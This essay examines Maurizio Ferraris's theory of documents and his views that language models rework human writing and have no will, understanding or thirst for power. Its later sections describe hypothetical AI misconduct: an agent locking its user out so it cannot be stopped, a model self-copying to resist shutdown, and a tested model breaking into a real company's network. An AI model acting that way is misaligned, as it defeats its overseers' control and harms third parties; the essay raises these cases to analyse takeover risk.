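# Maurizio Ferraris on ChatGPT and large language models

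## Who Ferraris is and the theory of documents behind his columns

Maurizio Ferraris, born in Turin in 1956, is an Italian philosopher who teaches theoretical philosophy at the University of Turin and writes about artificial intelligence in newspapers and books. He holds that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, reworks what people have already written, that it neither understands nor wants anything, and that people who fear it will replace them misunderstand what it is. He also argues that ordinary people should get a share of the proceeds from such systems, because the records that feed the systems come from their lives. These views rest on a theory of documents that he worked out well before ChatGPT existed.

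He took his degree at Turin in 1979 under Gianni Vattimo, an Italian philosopher of interpretation, and, according to the European Graduate School's biography, *Maurizio Ferraris*, also studied in Paris under Jacques Derrida, who argued that writing is far more than a copy of speech. Derrida influenced him more. In *Isteresi ed esteriorizzazione dell'umano*, a long interview by Fossati Levi (2023) for the philosophy journal *Lo Sguardo*, Ferraris said he had reached most of the other thinkers he was indebted to through Derrida. He moved away from Vattimo and became known for "new realism", the view that the world exists and resists us whatever we think or say about it, which he proposed against the postmodern idea that there are only interpretations. The University of Bonn's page *Prof. Dr. Maurizio Ferraris* also lists him as visiting professor for "AI in the Human Context" from February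 to July 2023.

Many of Ferraris's remarks on AI appear in the press. He wrote for the culture supplement of *Il Sole 24 Ore* from 1989 to 2010 and then for *la Repubblica*, where he launched new realism in August 2011. The catalogue site newitalianbooks, in its notice of *La pelle* (2025), his book on thinking in the age of AI, lists him as a columnist for the Milan daily *Corriere della Sera*. A reasonable guess is that he changed papers around 2021, based on two undated biographies. His laboratory's biography, Labont's *Maurizio Ferraris*, places him at the *Corriere* and gives two books from 2021 as his latest, while TEDxRoma's *Maurizio Ferraris*, which looks older, places him at *la Repubblica*.

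*If ChatGPT is just a tool* (2024), a blog post, cites an article Ferraris wrote on ChatGPT in the *Corriere* of 7 December 2023. The same paper printed his *Il treno nascosto dei dati* (2025), on who should profit from people's data, on 23 December 2025. The public record of his columns is thin, and it seems to contain nothing from *la Repubblica* on generative AI (programs that produce text or images) since 2023. Other papers interview him. Francia (2021) asked him whether people will one day be free of work, in *Il welfare digitale cambierà la paura in legittima speranza di progresso*, an interview for the Turin daily *La Stampa*.

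### Documentality

A debt is not a physical object, but a family can lose its house because of one. Ferraris's theory of documentality holds that social things such as debts, marriages and money exist because someone or something has recorded acts.

Ferraris begins by sorting objects into classes. Physical objects, such as mountains, exist in space and time whether or not anyone knows about them. Ideal objects, such as numbers and theorems, are also independent of people, but they have no place or date. Social objects, such as mortgages, have a date and need people both to create them and to keep them in existence. *New Realism, Documentality and the Emergence of Normativity* puts artefacts in a class of their own because people make them but they don't need people afterwards. An animal can still shelter under a table, for example, but can't use a mortgage in any comparable way.

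The best-known rival account comes from the American philosopher John Searle, who held that a physical thing X counts as a social thing Y in a context C. For example, a piece of paper counts as a five-dollar bill in the United States. This works well for banknotes but poorly for debts, since it is hard to say which physical thing counts as the debt, and Ferraris presses this objection. He also distrusts "collective intentionality", the shared attitude ("we take this to be money") that, in Searle's account, makes the physical thing count as the social one. Ferraris finds this attitude mysterious, whereas anyone can look at a document.

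His own rule is "Object = Inscribed Act". A social object results from an act that involves at least two people, or a person and a machine standing in for another, and that leaves a recording. The recording can be on nearly anything, "from marble to neurons" (Ferraris 2007). Derrida had written that there is nothing outside the text. Mountains exist without being recorded, so Ferraris narrows this to a claim he thinks he can defend, that there is nothing *social* outside the text.

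Suppose Anna lends her friend Bruno 200 euros and he promises to pay her back in June. The number 200 is an ideal object and the paper of the banknotes is a physical one, but the debt is neither. It begins when Anna hears Bruno's promise, and at first it is inscribed only in their memories. If Bruno had promised silently, to himself, there would be no debt. Ferraris and Martino (2018), in *What is Documediality and why Traces, Documents and Archives are Normative*, treat an unspoken promise as a private fantasy that nobody can blame its maker for not keeping. If Bruno forgets the loan, Anna can remind him, but if they both forget it, then on this theory the debt no longer exists, even though Bruno did receive the money.

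Now suppose Anna and Bruno write the loan down and sign it. In the chapter on new realism, Ferraris says that other people can read and copy outer writing, unlike the inner kind, and that it can outlive its authors. Anna's heirs could now claim the money from Bruno's. Ferraris calls the signed slip a strong document, which is the record of an act, made according to a society's rules. A weak document is the record of a fact. If the café has a security camera, its footage of the banknotes changing hands is a weak document, because nobody made it to bind anyone. Ferraris and Martino give the example of a murderer's fingerprints, which were not left as a document but which the police can turn into evidence. The footage might similarly help Anna show that money changed hands, but not whether it was a loan or a gift.

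The theory deals well with the old puzzle of how social objects can depend on minds and yet exist without anyone's attention. A country can be in recession before anyone suspects it, and a constitution stays in force when nobody is thinking about it. This would be odd if the social world consisted of shared thoughts, but it is to be expected if that world rests on recordings, which last whether or not anyone attends to them.

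In *What Documents Cannot Do* (2014), Richard Davies, a philosopher at the University of Bergamo, rejects the rule, arguing that documents do not create social objects and at most corroborate some social facts. He seems right about the slip of paper in the café, because the debt existed before the slip. Ferraris's reply is that the two memories were already an inscription and the paper merely improved on them. But if any memory counts as a recording, the rule comes close to the observation that a social thing lasts as long as some trace of it does, which is less interesting than the idea that society depends on archives. The rule also still seems wrong about the case in which both people forget the debt, since many would say that Bruno owes the money and has forgotten that he owes it.

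Ferraris himself raises a different difficulty, which is what separates a valid document from one that has lost its force. Old European banknotes still carry every mark they had when shops accepted them, and a repealed constitution is written down as fully as the current one. He answers in the same chapter that the institutions behind a banknote are themselves made of documents, which rest on further documents, without end. He thinks norms and intentions grow out of recording and repetition, much as an advertiser hopes that people will come to want something if they hear a message often enough. As proof, he offers a thought experiment in which everyone loses all memory and all records, and the norms vanish as well.

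They probably would. But this shows only that norms require recordings, and the objection was that recordings are not enough. Ferraris partly concedes this when he adds that the social must also include the practice that makes a recording valid. In 2007 he had presented documentality as the necessary *and sufficient* conditions for being a social object. The claim of necessity is the one worth keeping, and his case about AI mostly relies on it, since he argues that human culture depends on traces and that traces can pile up where a machine can process them.

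### From the registry office to the web

People make signed slips, wills and marriage registers deliberately. *Documanità* (2021), published in English as *Doc-Humanity* a year later, is about what happens when documents are no longer made deliberately. Ferraris and Martino had already described how documents, once deliberate and rare, are neither on the web. If Anna sends Bruno the 200 euros through a payment app, she means to record the transfer. The app may well also record the time, her location, the model of her phone and the fact that she opened the app twice before she paid, none of which she meant to record.

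Ferraris and Martino conclude that the line between strong and weak documents has shifted, because a trace left online is already a strong document, partly written and coded without its author's knowledge. This conclusion goes too far. By the original definition, a strong document records an act that binds people under social rules, and a log entry recording that Anna opened an app at 9.14 binds nobody. It is much more like the fingerprint. One could argue that the rule allows a machine to be the second party, so that a click is an act between a person and a platform. That is convincing for a purchase, but much less so for idle scrolling. In practice, though, online traces are already dated, labelled and ready to be sorted, so they don't need a detective to collect them as fingerprints do.

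The book's central term is hysteresis, a word from physics for effects that persist after their cause has gone, as when iron stays magnetic after a magnet is removed. Ferraris uses it for everything that recording makes possible, and in the conversation with Fossati Levi he divides it into four elements. The simplest is the recording itself, which matters because it is the only remedy for a person with total amnesia. Recording allows the second element, iteration, because people can repeat what they have kept and so build on it. An ape, he says, may use a stick to knock down fruit and then leave it under the tree, whereas a human being who has trimmed a good stick takes it along and keeps benefiting from that effort. The third is alteration, where quantity turns into quality. The position of one phone means very little, but a million phones in one place probably mean a concert. The last element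 is interruption. Everything ends, but only living beings are under pressure because of it, and this pressure gives the other elements their purpose.

The phones are a good example, but their data show nothing about a concert until somebody looks for one. Ferraris makes this point himself, and it is partly why he includes interruption in his list. He thinks only creatures that have needs and die have any interest in what a collection of recordings might mean.

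Ferraris insists that nobody planned any of this. The inventors of computers and the internet had other aims, and the founders of the social networks expected to make money by selling advertising space, not by collecting their users' data. He remarks that as late as 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty was still looking for the capital of the twenty-first century in finance. Meanwhile, recording devices moved closer to the body. Desktop computers recorded mostly work, social networks added part of private life, and then people began carrying smartphones everywhere. Ferraris sees the virtual-reality "metaverse" as another way to observe people from close up, so he rejects the complaint that digital life is making the world less real.

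In their review of the book, *Maurizio Ferraris. Documanità*, Giacomini and Taddio (2021) quote Ferraris as saying that every recording is actual or potential capital, and that the warning "if it's free, the product is you" is backwards because the user is the producer. From this he derives "webfare", a welfare system funded by the value of people's data.

### From recordings to language models

Several years before ChatGPT, Ferraris and Martino gave an example that clearly anticipates it, Google's translation service. For much of the twentieth century, people imagined that a translating machine would have to apply the subtle rules of human language. Ferraris and Martino describe Google's service as a powerful calculator working on an enormous quantity of texts and translations that people had put on the web. They say it relied on abundance, with no fine judgement. Abundance is about half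 of the explanation, because the service needed both the texts and methods for learning from them. It became much better after 2016, when Google switched to neural networks, programs that adjust themselves to fit examples.

A large language model, the kind of program ChatGPT runs on, takes the same approach much further. It is trained to predict the next piece of text. Its developers collect a vast body of writing and cut it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a neural network with billions or more adjustable numbers. During training, it receives a stretch of text and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. After trillions of such steps, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further on sample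 conversations, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. To write a reply, the model calculates the likely next tokens, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Recent models often write out long working before they answer, and many can search the web or run programs. Training leaves behind a very large set of numbers rather than files of text that the model looks up, though it can reproduce some passages word for word, mainly ones that occurred many times in training. This complicates Ferraris's description of ChatGPT as a library.

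## Language models as a reworking of recorded human writing

In Ferraris's account, people act and write, and archives and devices store the traces. Training extracts statistical regularities from those traces. When someone asks a question, he holds, the model returns the old material in a new arrangement.

Suppose Bruno's father, Piero, dies, and Anna asks ChatGPT for a letter of condolence. She mentions that Piero kept bees. People have written such letters for centuries, and many are now online in etiquette guides, memorial pages and published correspondence. The model's numbers reflect how these letters tend to go. Say the reply has got as far as "I will always remember your father's". Here are some made-up probabilities for the next word, purely as an illustration:

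| Next word | Request without the bees | Request with the bees |
|---|---|---|
| kindness | 34% | 21% |
| smile | 18% | 9% |
| stories | 11% | 8% |
| honey | 0.1% | 27% |
| all other words | 36.9% | 35% |

If the program picks "honey", it might continue with "which he gave to everyone in the street". Perhaps nobody has ever written that about anyone's father. It may also be false, because Anna said nothing about Piero giving honey away.

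A language model learns the link between bees and honey in training, without a programmer entering it. As Plebe explains in *Inquietudini e misteri della mente artificiale* (2023), a neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. In an influential method from 2013, training adjusts each word's list to predict the words just before and after it, and words with related meanings end up with similar lists. ChatGPT uses the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, which also scores how much each word in a text matters to every other word. The rules for computing these scores are also learned in training. Plebe thinks it is still a mystery why such simple steps produce such a command of language.

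### Plato, table legs and a library

Ferraris thinks AI is much less new than it looks. His article *Intelligence as a human life form* (2024) begins with a myth from Plato's *Phaedrus*. Thoth, an Egyptian demigod, offers the pharaoh Thamus the invention of writing and praises it as a *pharmakon*, a remedy, for memory. The word can also mean poison, and Thamus takes it that way. He fears that people who rely on notes will stop exercising their memories, and that readers will get no answers from a text, or be misled by it, when its author is absent. Ferraris thinks people now make the same complaint about ChatGPT. He adds that books threatened to compete with the school Plato ran, and that Plato's attack on writing survives only because he wrote it down.

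The comparison works well for memory and vested interests. It works less well for silence because ChatGPT, unlike a scroll, can answer a reader who asks what a passage means, although its answer may be wrong.

Ferraris concludes that AI has existed at least since the invention of writing. He defines AI as any technical augmentation that can enhance and automate the functions of natural intelligence. Writing enhances memory, but it hardly automates anything, since a reader has to do the work again each time. A definition that covers both a clay tablet and ChatGPT also makes it too easy to conclude that AI is nothing new.

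He also argues that "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence" is a catachresis, a word borrowed for a vague resemblance because no proper one exists, as with the leg of a table. On this view, fearing that AI will seize power is like worrying that a table leg might start walking. He is probably right about the word, but people have to examine models to learn how much they have in common with minds. Ferraris settles that question in advance by defining natural intelligence as the human life form itself, so no machine could qualify whatever it did. Plebe describes how the computing pioneer Alan Turing tried to prevent this kind of argument in 1950. Whatever task a computer masters, someone can say that real intelligence is something else, so Turing proposed a fixed test in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person by conversation.

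Ferraris describes the model as a vast "Babel-like library" that people can interact with, rather than a mechanical mind. He considers it a complex tool, but fundamentally no different from an automatic lawnmower. The library alludes to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library of every possible book, nearly all of them gibberish. The comparison is harmless if he means only that the library is enormous. Taken further, it is misleading, because training makes a model extremely unlikely to produce gibberish. Nor could anyone find a stored text that Anna's letter came from.

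Ferraris uses a better image in his chapter on AI and schools for *La scuola che cambia*, by Cresta, Spicci and colleagues (Sanoma, December 2025). He calls writing the first AI, and the most powerful, since it needs neither electricity nor supercomputers. Today's AI, he writes, "capitalises" the great archive of human writing. Capital is the product of past work that people use to make new things, which fairly describes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

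Most of the chapter is practical. Ferraris follows a maxim of the novelist and scholar Umberto Eco, that a computer is a stupid machine for helping intelligent people. To test the maxim, he asks a chatbot how schools can use AI, whether pupils can use it to copy, and what its phrase "conscious and regulated use" means. The answers are platitudes, but the test is a little unfair because he asks very general questions and demands a concise academic style every time.

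He then lists nine uses he has found for AI. One is to have it summarise a draft. If the summary praises the draft's depth but doesn't state its subject, the draft is unclear or empty. While preparing a course, Ferraris also put all his books of the last five years into one file and used AI to question it. He found unexpected consistencies, unwelcome contradictions and some answers he had never thought of. Yet a few lines later he writes that AI has never given him ideas. He reconciles the two by crediting the text rather than the AI, since any text can surprise even its author. That is plausible where his books already implied the answer. But most people would count an answer he had never thought of as an idea, and he got it by using AI.

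### Information or documents

Ferraris's view of AI as an archive goes back to a disagreement with Luciano Floridi that predates ChatGPT. Floridi, a philosopher of information, calls the environment created by digital technology the "infosphere". In *Web tolemaico e web copernicano* (2021), Ferraris replies that information is the smallest part of the web and rests on a "docusphere" of documents, which record what people do and need not inform anyone. The docusphere rests in turn on the biosphere, where people live and have needs. He uses the same three spheres in *L'inconscio artificiale* (2021), which compares the web to memory or the unconscious.

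Ferraris argues that people act first, that their actions are then recorded in documents, and that information comes only at the end, if someone has the tools to extract it. In the view he opposes, people start with information, fix it in documents and act on it. One reason for his order is that people do many things online, such as opening videos out of boredom, without meaning to tell anybody anything. Another is that false information is no more information than a false diamond is a diamond, so an archive that keeps everything can't consist of information. He compares the web to a book in Hungarian, which a reader who doesn't know the language can recognise only as a book. Ordinary users are in this position with the data about their behaviour, but the platforms can interpret it.

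Next-word training favours whatever people tend to write, so common falsehoods shape the model just as common truths do. The sentence about Piero's honey may be good evidence of how people write about dead beekeepers, but it isn't yet information about Piero. Anna has to find out whether it is true, and she is more likely to check if she thinks of the letter as a document that needs interpreting.

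Language models also fit awkwardly with Ferraris's 2021 view that the web's value lay mainly in traces of behaviour, with explicit communication a minor part. ChatGPT owes most of its ability to explicit communication, text that people wrote for others to read. He could rightly reply that writing is behaviour too, and training treats it as such, but this makes his contrast with Floridi much less sharp. In any case, the two hold similar views on what AI lacks. In *Luciano Floridi*, Fontevecchia (2026) introduces an interview with Floridi by summarising his view that AI is agency without intelligence, which acts and has effects but understands nothing.

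### What reinforcement learning adds

Recent models learn from their own attempts at problems as well as from the archive. Since about 2024, leading developers have commonly trained them by reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem, for example, and a checking program gives each attempt 1 point if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. People supply the problems and the checker, but the model generates the worked solutions. In games such as Go, reinforcement learning has produced new strategies and better play than any human's.

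Ferraris has some support here, though. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeded. The choice of *k* matters because a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will usually fail if it gets only one, but has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the larger of the original models led by about 9% at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones. If so, reinforcement learning mostly reworks what the model had already learned from the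 archive.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the measure counts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. When it required the reasoning to be correct too, it found that the training helped at every value of *k*. Yue and colleagues had foreseen the problem and checked some reasoning by hand. For 24 of 25 hard questions in one set, the original model had produced at least one valid solution, but the sample is small.

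*The Invisible Leash* (2025) mostly agrees with Yue and colleagues, while *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) finds that models can learn to combine simpler steps they can already manage into complex lines of reasoning that the original model lacked. The question seems open. Yue and colleagues mainly used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are small compared with leading systems, so their result is weak evidence about what those systems learn.

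It is also unclear what it means for a solution to be "already in" the original model. Yue and colleagues point out that even choosing words at random would produce the right reasoning, given an astronomical number of attempts. Borges's library contains every proof in this sense, but that doesn't help a mathematician. The important factor is how many attempts a solution takes. If training makes a one-in-a-billion solution likely, that solution is for practical purposes a new discovery.

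### The unit distance proof

A result from May 2026 is a harder test of the claim that models only rework old material. Place *n* points on a plane and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles of the same side length that share a side give five. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős used a grid to get somewhat more than *n* pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that the maximum is $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as *n* grows. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding ever larger sets of points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number above zero.

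Nine mathematicians simplified the proof and traced the sources of its ideas. Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that Erdős's grid corresponds to a simple number field, formed by adding the roots of an equation to the ordinary fractions. Some numbers in such a field lie exactly one unit from zero. Adding one of them to a point moves the point by one unit, so a field with many such numbers can give many unit distances.

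Mathematicians had counted these numbers before, but in a fixed field, whereas the model used an infinite sequence of larger and larger fields. Such sequences were already in the literature, and coding theorists had used them for other purposes. Even the idea of trying number fields was not entirely new, though most experts perhaps believed the conjecture. The model's written reasoning includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look."

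If "recombination" means stitching together existing passages, this proof refutes the claim, because the decisive step was in none of them. If it means arranging known words and symbols in a new way, the claim covers the proof, but it also covers everything people have ever written, so it excludes nothing. A more interesting reading is that the model combined known ideas in a way nobody had before. This describes the proof well, but it also describes much good mathematics by people, so it doesn't set the model apart from them.

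The claim still excludes facts that nobody recorded and that don't follow from anything recorded, such as what Piero said to Bruno on his last evening. No rearrangement of the archive will yield them. A machine can reach a theorem by reasoning, though, because theorems follow from axioms.

Later work suggests that the ingredients of the proof were within reach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, reached the same central construction after 15 rounds of exploration. This is weaker evidence than the original proof because the people who set up the run already knew the conjecture was false.

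The counterexample also inspired four mathematicians to disprove another old conjecture, which held that a set of real numbers must have either very many different sums or very many different products. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) shows that a public model released before their proof could have disproved the conjecture unaided. So "human writing" no longer quite describes the archive that people and machines draw on, because it now includes important work by machines.

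Ferraris's best reply is that he never denied that machines could do such things. He wrote in 2024 that AI can never surpass natural intelligence, but he granted that it might be "infinitely more skilled". In 2021 he had argued that external aids have outdone the unaided mind ever since someone carved a bone to track the phases of the moon, and he cited the mathematician Leonhard Euler, who used to say that all his mathematics was in his pencil. The pencil is a poor comparison, because Euler still had to think of every step himself. But since Ferraris concedes that machines may be more skilled than people, no feat of mathematics can count against him. The concession also means that he can't use recombination to explain why machines fall short of people, and has to rely on his claim that only a living body can have intentions and needs.

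## Why he says the models neither understand nor want anything

Ferraris made this claim about living bodies in the *Corriere della Sera* of 7 December 2023, in a column whose title called ChatGPT just a tool. *If ChatGPT is just a tool* paraphrases him as holding that people have a soul, and therefore intentions, fears, expectations, will and feelings, whereas a tool can at most imitate these through statistical correlations. "Soul" here doesn't mean anything immortal. Three months later, in his article on intelligence as a human life form, Ferraris gave nearly the same list and wrote that only an intelligence with a body can have such things. He thinks this is why people put questions to ChatGPT and not the other way round. (ChatGPT does often ask what a user meant, but he would presumably reply that the question serves the user's purposes.)

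The fullest version of the argument is older than ChatGPT. Ferraris (2019), in *Responsività*, an essay on what separates people from automata, argued roughly as follows:

1. An organism has a metabolism, so it must keep taking in energy or it falls apart.
2. It has only one life. A computer can go from on to off and back to on, but a dead animal stays dead.
3. Because an organism can run out of food and time, things matter to it. It feels hunger and thirst, and in more complex animals fear, boredom, desire and ambition grow out of such needs.
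4. A machine is under no such pressure, so it has no ends of its own. It has only an external purpose, which comes from its maker or user.

He writes that banknotes left in a drawer for a year stay as they were, but trout in a bucket do not. A radio doesn't grow when plugged in, though he grants in passing that neural networks have something a little like growth. He told Fossati Levi that a computer with a flat battery doesn't suffer or fight another computer for its battery. *Archeologia dello spirito* (Ferraris, 2023) contrasts a thermostat, which doesn't intend to regulate the temperature, with a newborn mammal, which wants milk.

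If Anna tells ChatGPT that Piero has died, it will probably write that it is sorry. It follows from Ferraris's view that this sentence expresses nobody's sorrow, because Piero's death cannot matter to ChatGPT. If Anna copies the sentence into her letter and signs it, it expresses her sorrow, much as a printed card would.

### The skin

*La pelle* ("The Skin"), which Il Mulino published in 2025, sums up the argument in the image of skin. In a passage translated by newitalianbooks, Ferraris calls the skin the seat of sensitivity and also "the living envelope of a willing organism". He plays on an Italian idiom in which people who fight to the last sell their skin dearly. The book develops an idea from *Doppio senso* (Ferraris 2024), which takes up Freud's suggestion that the skin and the cerebral cortex have a common origin. Both do develop from the outer layer of the embryo. But tooth enamel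 does too, and a common origin doesn't show that thinking requires skin.

Fedriga (2025), in *Salvare la pelle*, a favourable review for the web magazine Doppiozero, explains what having a skin is supposed to add. Without a body, a machine has no world for its statements to be true or false about. Without a will, it can't give anything a meaning, so it can only continue a line that someone else has started. Fedriga also traces the belief that machines think to a mistake about language. People take sentences to be faithful reports of mental states, so they assume that whatever produces the sentences has those states.

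Fedriga reports that even an artificial skin wouldn't help, because the robot would still lack the need that drives an organism to survive and choose. This is sensible, but it makes the skin itself rather unimportant. A robot with cameras and touch sensors can report that a cup is on the table, and the report is true or false. If the robot still lacks anything, it lacks need, a point the 2019 essay had already made with little mention of skin.

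### Will, consciousness and understanding

Ferraris usually denies machines will, consciousness and understanding all at once, but his premises don't support the three denials equally well.

Ferraris's case is strongest on will. If wanting something means having a need that causes lasting harm when unmet, then today's language models want nothing. But a tomato plant has a metabolism, needs water and dies for good, yet it is probably never afraid or bored. Ferraris wrote in 2024 that will, fears and desires belong to organisms "from the simplest to the most sophisticated", which is hard to believe of yeast. So metabolism isn't enough for fear, and animals must have something else, presumably a nervous system. Once he admits that, he needs a separate argument that this other thing works only in a body with a metabolism.

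In a weaker sense of "want", a chess program wants to save its queen, because it picks moves according to whether they lead to a certain result. The argument about metabolism doesn't show that machines can't want things in this sense, and they plainly do.

He offers less on consciousness. In 2019 he called it little more than a side effect of culture on a memory housed in a human body. Language models have absorbed a great deal of culture and have some memory, so the lack of a human body must be what keeps them from being conscious, and he doesn't explain why it would. According to Doppiozero, the coordinators of the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science see no objective criteria for recognising conscious systems. If they are right, he may be correct that ChatGPT isn't conscious, but he has no good reason to be certain.

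Ferraris's argument that the models don't understand is his weakest, and he supplied the best objections to it himself. In an example from 2019, a supermarket scanner fails to read a barcode, so the cashier types in the number underneath. Ferraris says the cashier obviously understands the price no better than the scanner does when it works. The cashier has a body, memories and affections that the scanner lacks, but no special power of understanding, and Ferraris calls the belief in such a power a myth.

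He says much the same about reading. A reader can pass over the word CASA ("house") without thinking. Thinking starts when the reader finds COSA ("thing") where CASA would fit better and wonders which the writer meant. Ferraris says even this is only a more complex manipulation of signs. But a language model is very good at working out which word a writer meant, so by his 2019 standard it thinks.

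The most famous argument on Ferraris's side is the "Chinese room" of John Searle, whose account of money Ferraris rejects. The philosopher Mario De Caro cites it in an interview by Lavazza (2025), where he says there is strong disagreement over whether chatbots understand language. Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them, and Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not understanding. Ferraris can't easily use this argument, because he thinks that people mostly manipulate symbols too. He even told Fossati Levi that we should look for understanding outside the head, in what people have learned from others, the words they use and the books they have read. A model's training data contains a lot of this material.

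Ferraris can avoid this problem because, later in the 2019 essay, he assigns understanding to "reason", the ability to set ends, which only an organism can have. But then saying that a model doesn't understand means only that it has no ends of its own, and we learn nothing more about what the model can do.

### Intelligence in 2019 and in 2024

In 2019 Ferraris wrote that intelligence is the part of a human being that is identical to an automaton, because it records, calculates and repeats. On this view, nobody could tell people from machines by intelligence alone, and even an abacus thinks. In 2024 he wrote that "intelligence" in a machine is at best a metaphor.

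These statements contradict each other as they stand, but I think most of the conflict is in the vocabulary.

In 2019 he distinguished intelligence from reason and held that machines can have only the first. By 2024 he was using "intelligence" for the whole human form of life, including what he had called reason. The earlier wording is better because it makes clear what machines lack while leaving open how capable they may become. The later wording makes it easy to think that a machine's abilities are metaphorical too.

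The earlier essay goes too far elsewhere, though, in arguing that invention can never be automated because it arises when an organism's needs meet a machine's resources. Ferraris had in mind devices such as gunpowder and the mobile phone, and the new uses people found for them. But after the unit distance proof, it is hard to see why a system would need to have an organism's needs to find something new.

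The computer scientist Giuseppe Attardi takes a more radical view in *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), a thread on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre at Turin's Polytechnic. He was explaining why he wouldn't sign an open letter that said, among other things, that language models don't understand in the human sense. He wrote that nobody knows what human understanding is, so it makes little sense to deny that a system has it. He also considered the question irrelevant, because what matters is whether the system can do the tasks people give it.

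His point about definitions is too quick, since people can't define life well either and still know that a stone isn't alive. His point about tasks is stronger, and Ferraris has little reason to resist it because he grants that machines might be infinitely more skilled than people. But doing the task isn't all that counts. Anna can decide whether to use ChatGPT to translate a letter by looking at how well it translates, but that won't tell her whether it is sorry about Piero.

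Guido Vetere, another contributor to the thread, asked whether people know that the Earth isn't flat because they have seen it. Most have read or heard it, and he concluded that human knowledge is social and passes through texts. This is close to Ferraris's own view of documents, and it suggests that learning from texts doesn't rule out knowledge. One of the letter's promoters replied, in terms close to Ferraris's realism, that this works in mathematics but that in the rest of science the final test is reality.

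### Three objections

In the 2024 article, Ferraris answers several objections he adapted from an anonymous reviewer. One is that evolution has made human beings into vehicles for passing on genes, so they have an external purpose just as ChatGPT does. Ferraris accepts that people have many external purposes but says they also have an internal one. In his view, people made hammers and ChatGPT to meet human needs, whereas a beaver or a human being is born for no purpose except to live and, later, to die.

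This is right about where beavers come from, but a thing's origin doesn't settle whether it has needs. Breeders produced sheepdogs to herd sheep, and a sheepdog still wants food. A couple might have a child to take over the farm, and the child will still want milk. So the contrast between internal and external purposes matters less than the claim about needs. Ferraris came close to saying so in 2019, when he conceded that "internal purpose" is an absence of purpose, and that an organism is the thing most like a useless machine. People get most of their aims, such as a degree or a wedding, from the society around them. If these borrowed aims can become a person's own, then a machine can't be denied aims of its own just because it borrowed them.

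The reviewer also suggested that people follow rules, such as avoiding danger and seeking pleasure, much as ChatGPT follows the rules its developers set. Ferraris replies that society can impose its rules on a person's first nature, the living body, but that the body always prevails. A machine, he says, has no such first nature and stays inert without human intervention. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for him because they follow a principle against the body's strongest need. He could answer that the body still prevails, because they die. His remark about inertness has aged less well. People do have to start an AI agent, a model that can operate other programs by itself, but it may then take thousands of steps without help.

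The last objection is that future systems might come to value their own existence. Ferraris replies that one can attribute an internal purpose to a machine, but that it remains a simulation that originates with people. This may be a good answer to someone who worries that switching the machine off would be cruel. It doesn't settle whether the machine would resist, and is a poor answer to that question, because a program that simulates a wish to survive by copying itself to another computer still makes a real copy.

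### Whether machines could take over

Ferraris thinks it implausible that AI will seize power, because machines have no will, fears or desires, "let alone a thirst for power". In 2019 he called the contrary view a fallacy, and said people commit it in political discussions as well as science fiction.

He is right that some popular fears picture the machine as a tyrant, but the best-known philosophical case for worrying, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), doesn't. The 2024 article cites it as an example of the idea that AI is an unprecedented break in history, and doesn't discuss the book's main argument. Bostrom holds that a system can be extremely capable and have almost any goal, even a silly one such as making as many paperclips as possible. He adds that whatever the goal is, the system will usually achieve more of it by continuing to run, keeping the goal unchanged and gaining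 resources. It could therefore resist people and take what they need without hating them or enjoying power.

Suppose Bruno gives an AI agent access to his late father's mailbox and tells it to get the number of unanswered messages down to zero. The quickest method is to delete them all, but there is a 20% chance that Bruno will notice and stop the agent halfway. Deleting the messages therefore has an 80% chance of success, while locking Bruno out first raises that to nearly 100%. If the agent simply picks the plan most likely to succeed, it will lock him out. It doesn't need a metabolism or a fear of being stopped to do this, only the thin kind of wanting that a chess program has.

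Real models are trained on human writing and people's ratings, which makes them less fixed on a single goal, and most would probably reply to Bruno with a question about what he meant. Bostrom's argument also leads to a takeover, rather than a lost mailbox, only if the system is far more capable than its overseers. It shows that the absence of a thirst for power doesn't protect us from a takeover, but not that one is likely. Ferraris could blame Bruno for giving a bad instruction, and he may be right, but the messages would still be lost.

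A model can also do harm while following a reasonable instruction. Suppose testers tell a model to break into a practice network, but have left it connected to the internet by mistake. If the model ignores signs that a company's system is real and breaks in, it is still only pursuing the task the testers set. Such a case wouldn't show that the model wanted anything for itself, so it wouldn't refute Ferraris's claim about will. But it would undermine his reassurance, because the model would still have broken into a real company's system.

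### Moralizing a knife

Ferraris also concludes that ChatGPT can't be a moral agent. In 2024 he wrote that moralizing it makes no more sense than moralizing the daggers that killed Caesar. The rounded tip of a table knife embodies an ethical principle, but it doesn't make the knife a moral agent. Making a tool more complex doesn't make it one either, he argues, because a moral agent has to be an organism. He doesn't think being an organism is enough, since he considers "beaver ethics" as absurd as the ethics of mobile phones. In 2019 he had compared holding a computer responsible to moving ten euros from one trouser pocket to the other and calling it a loan.

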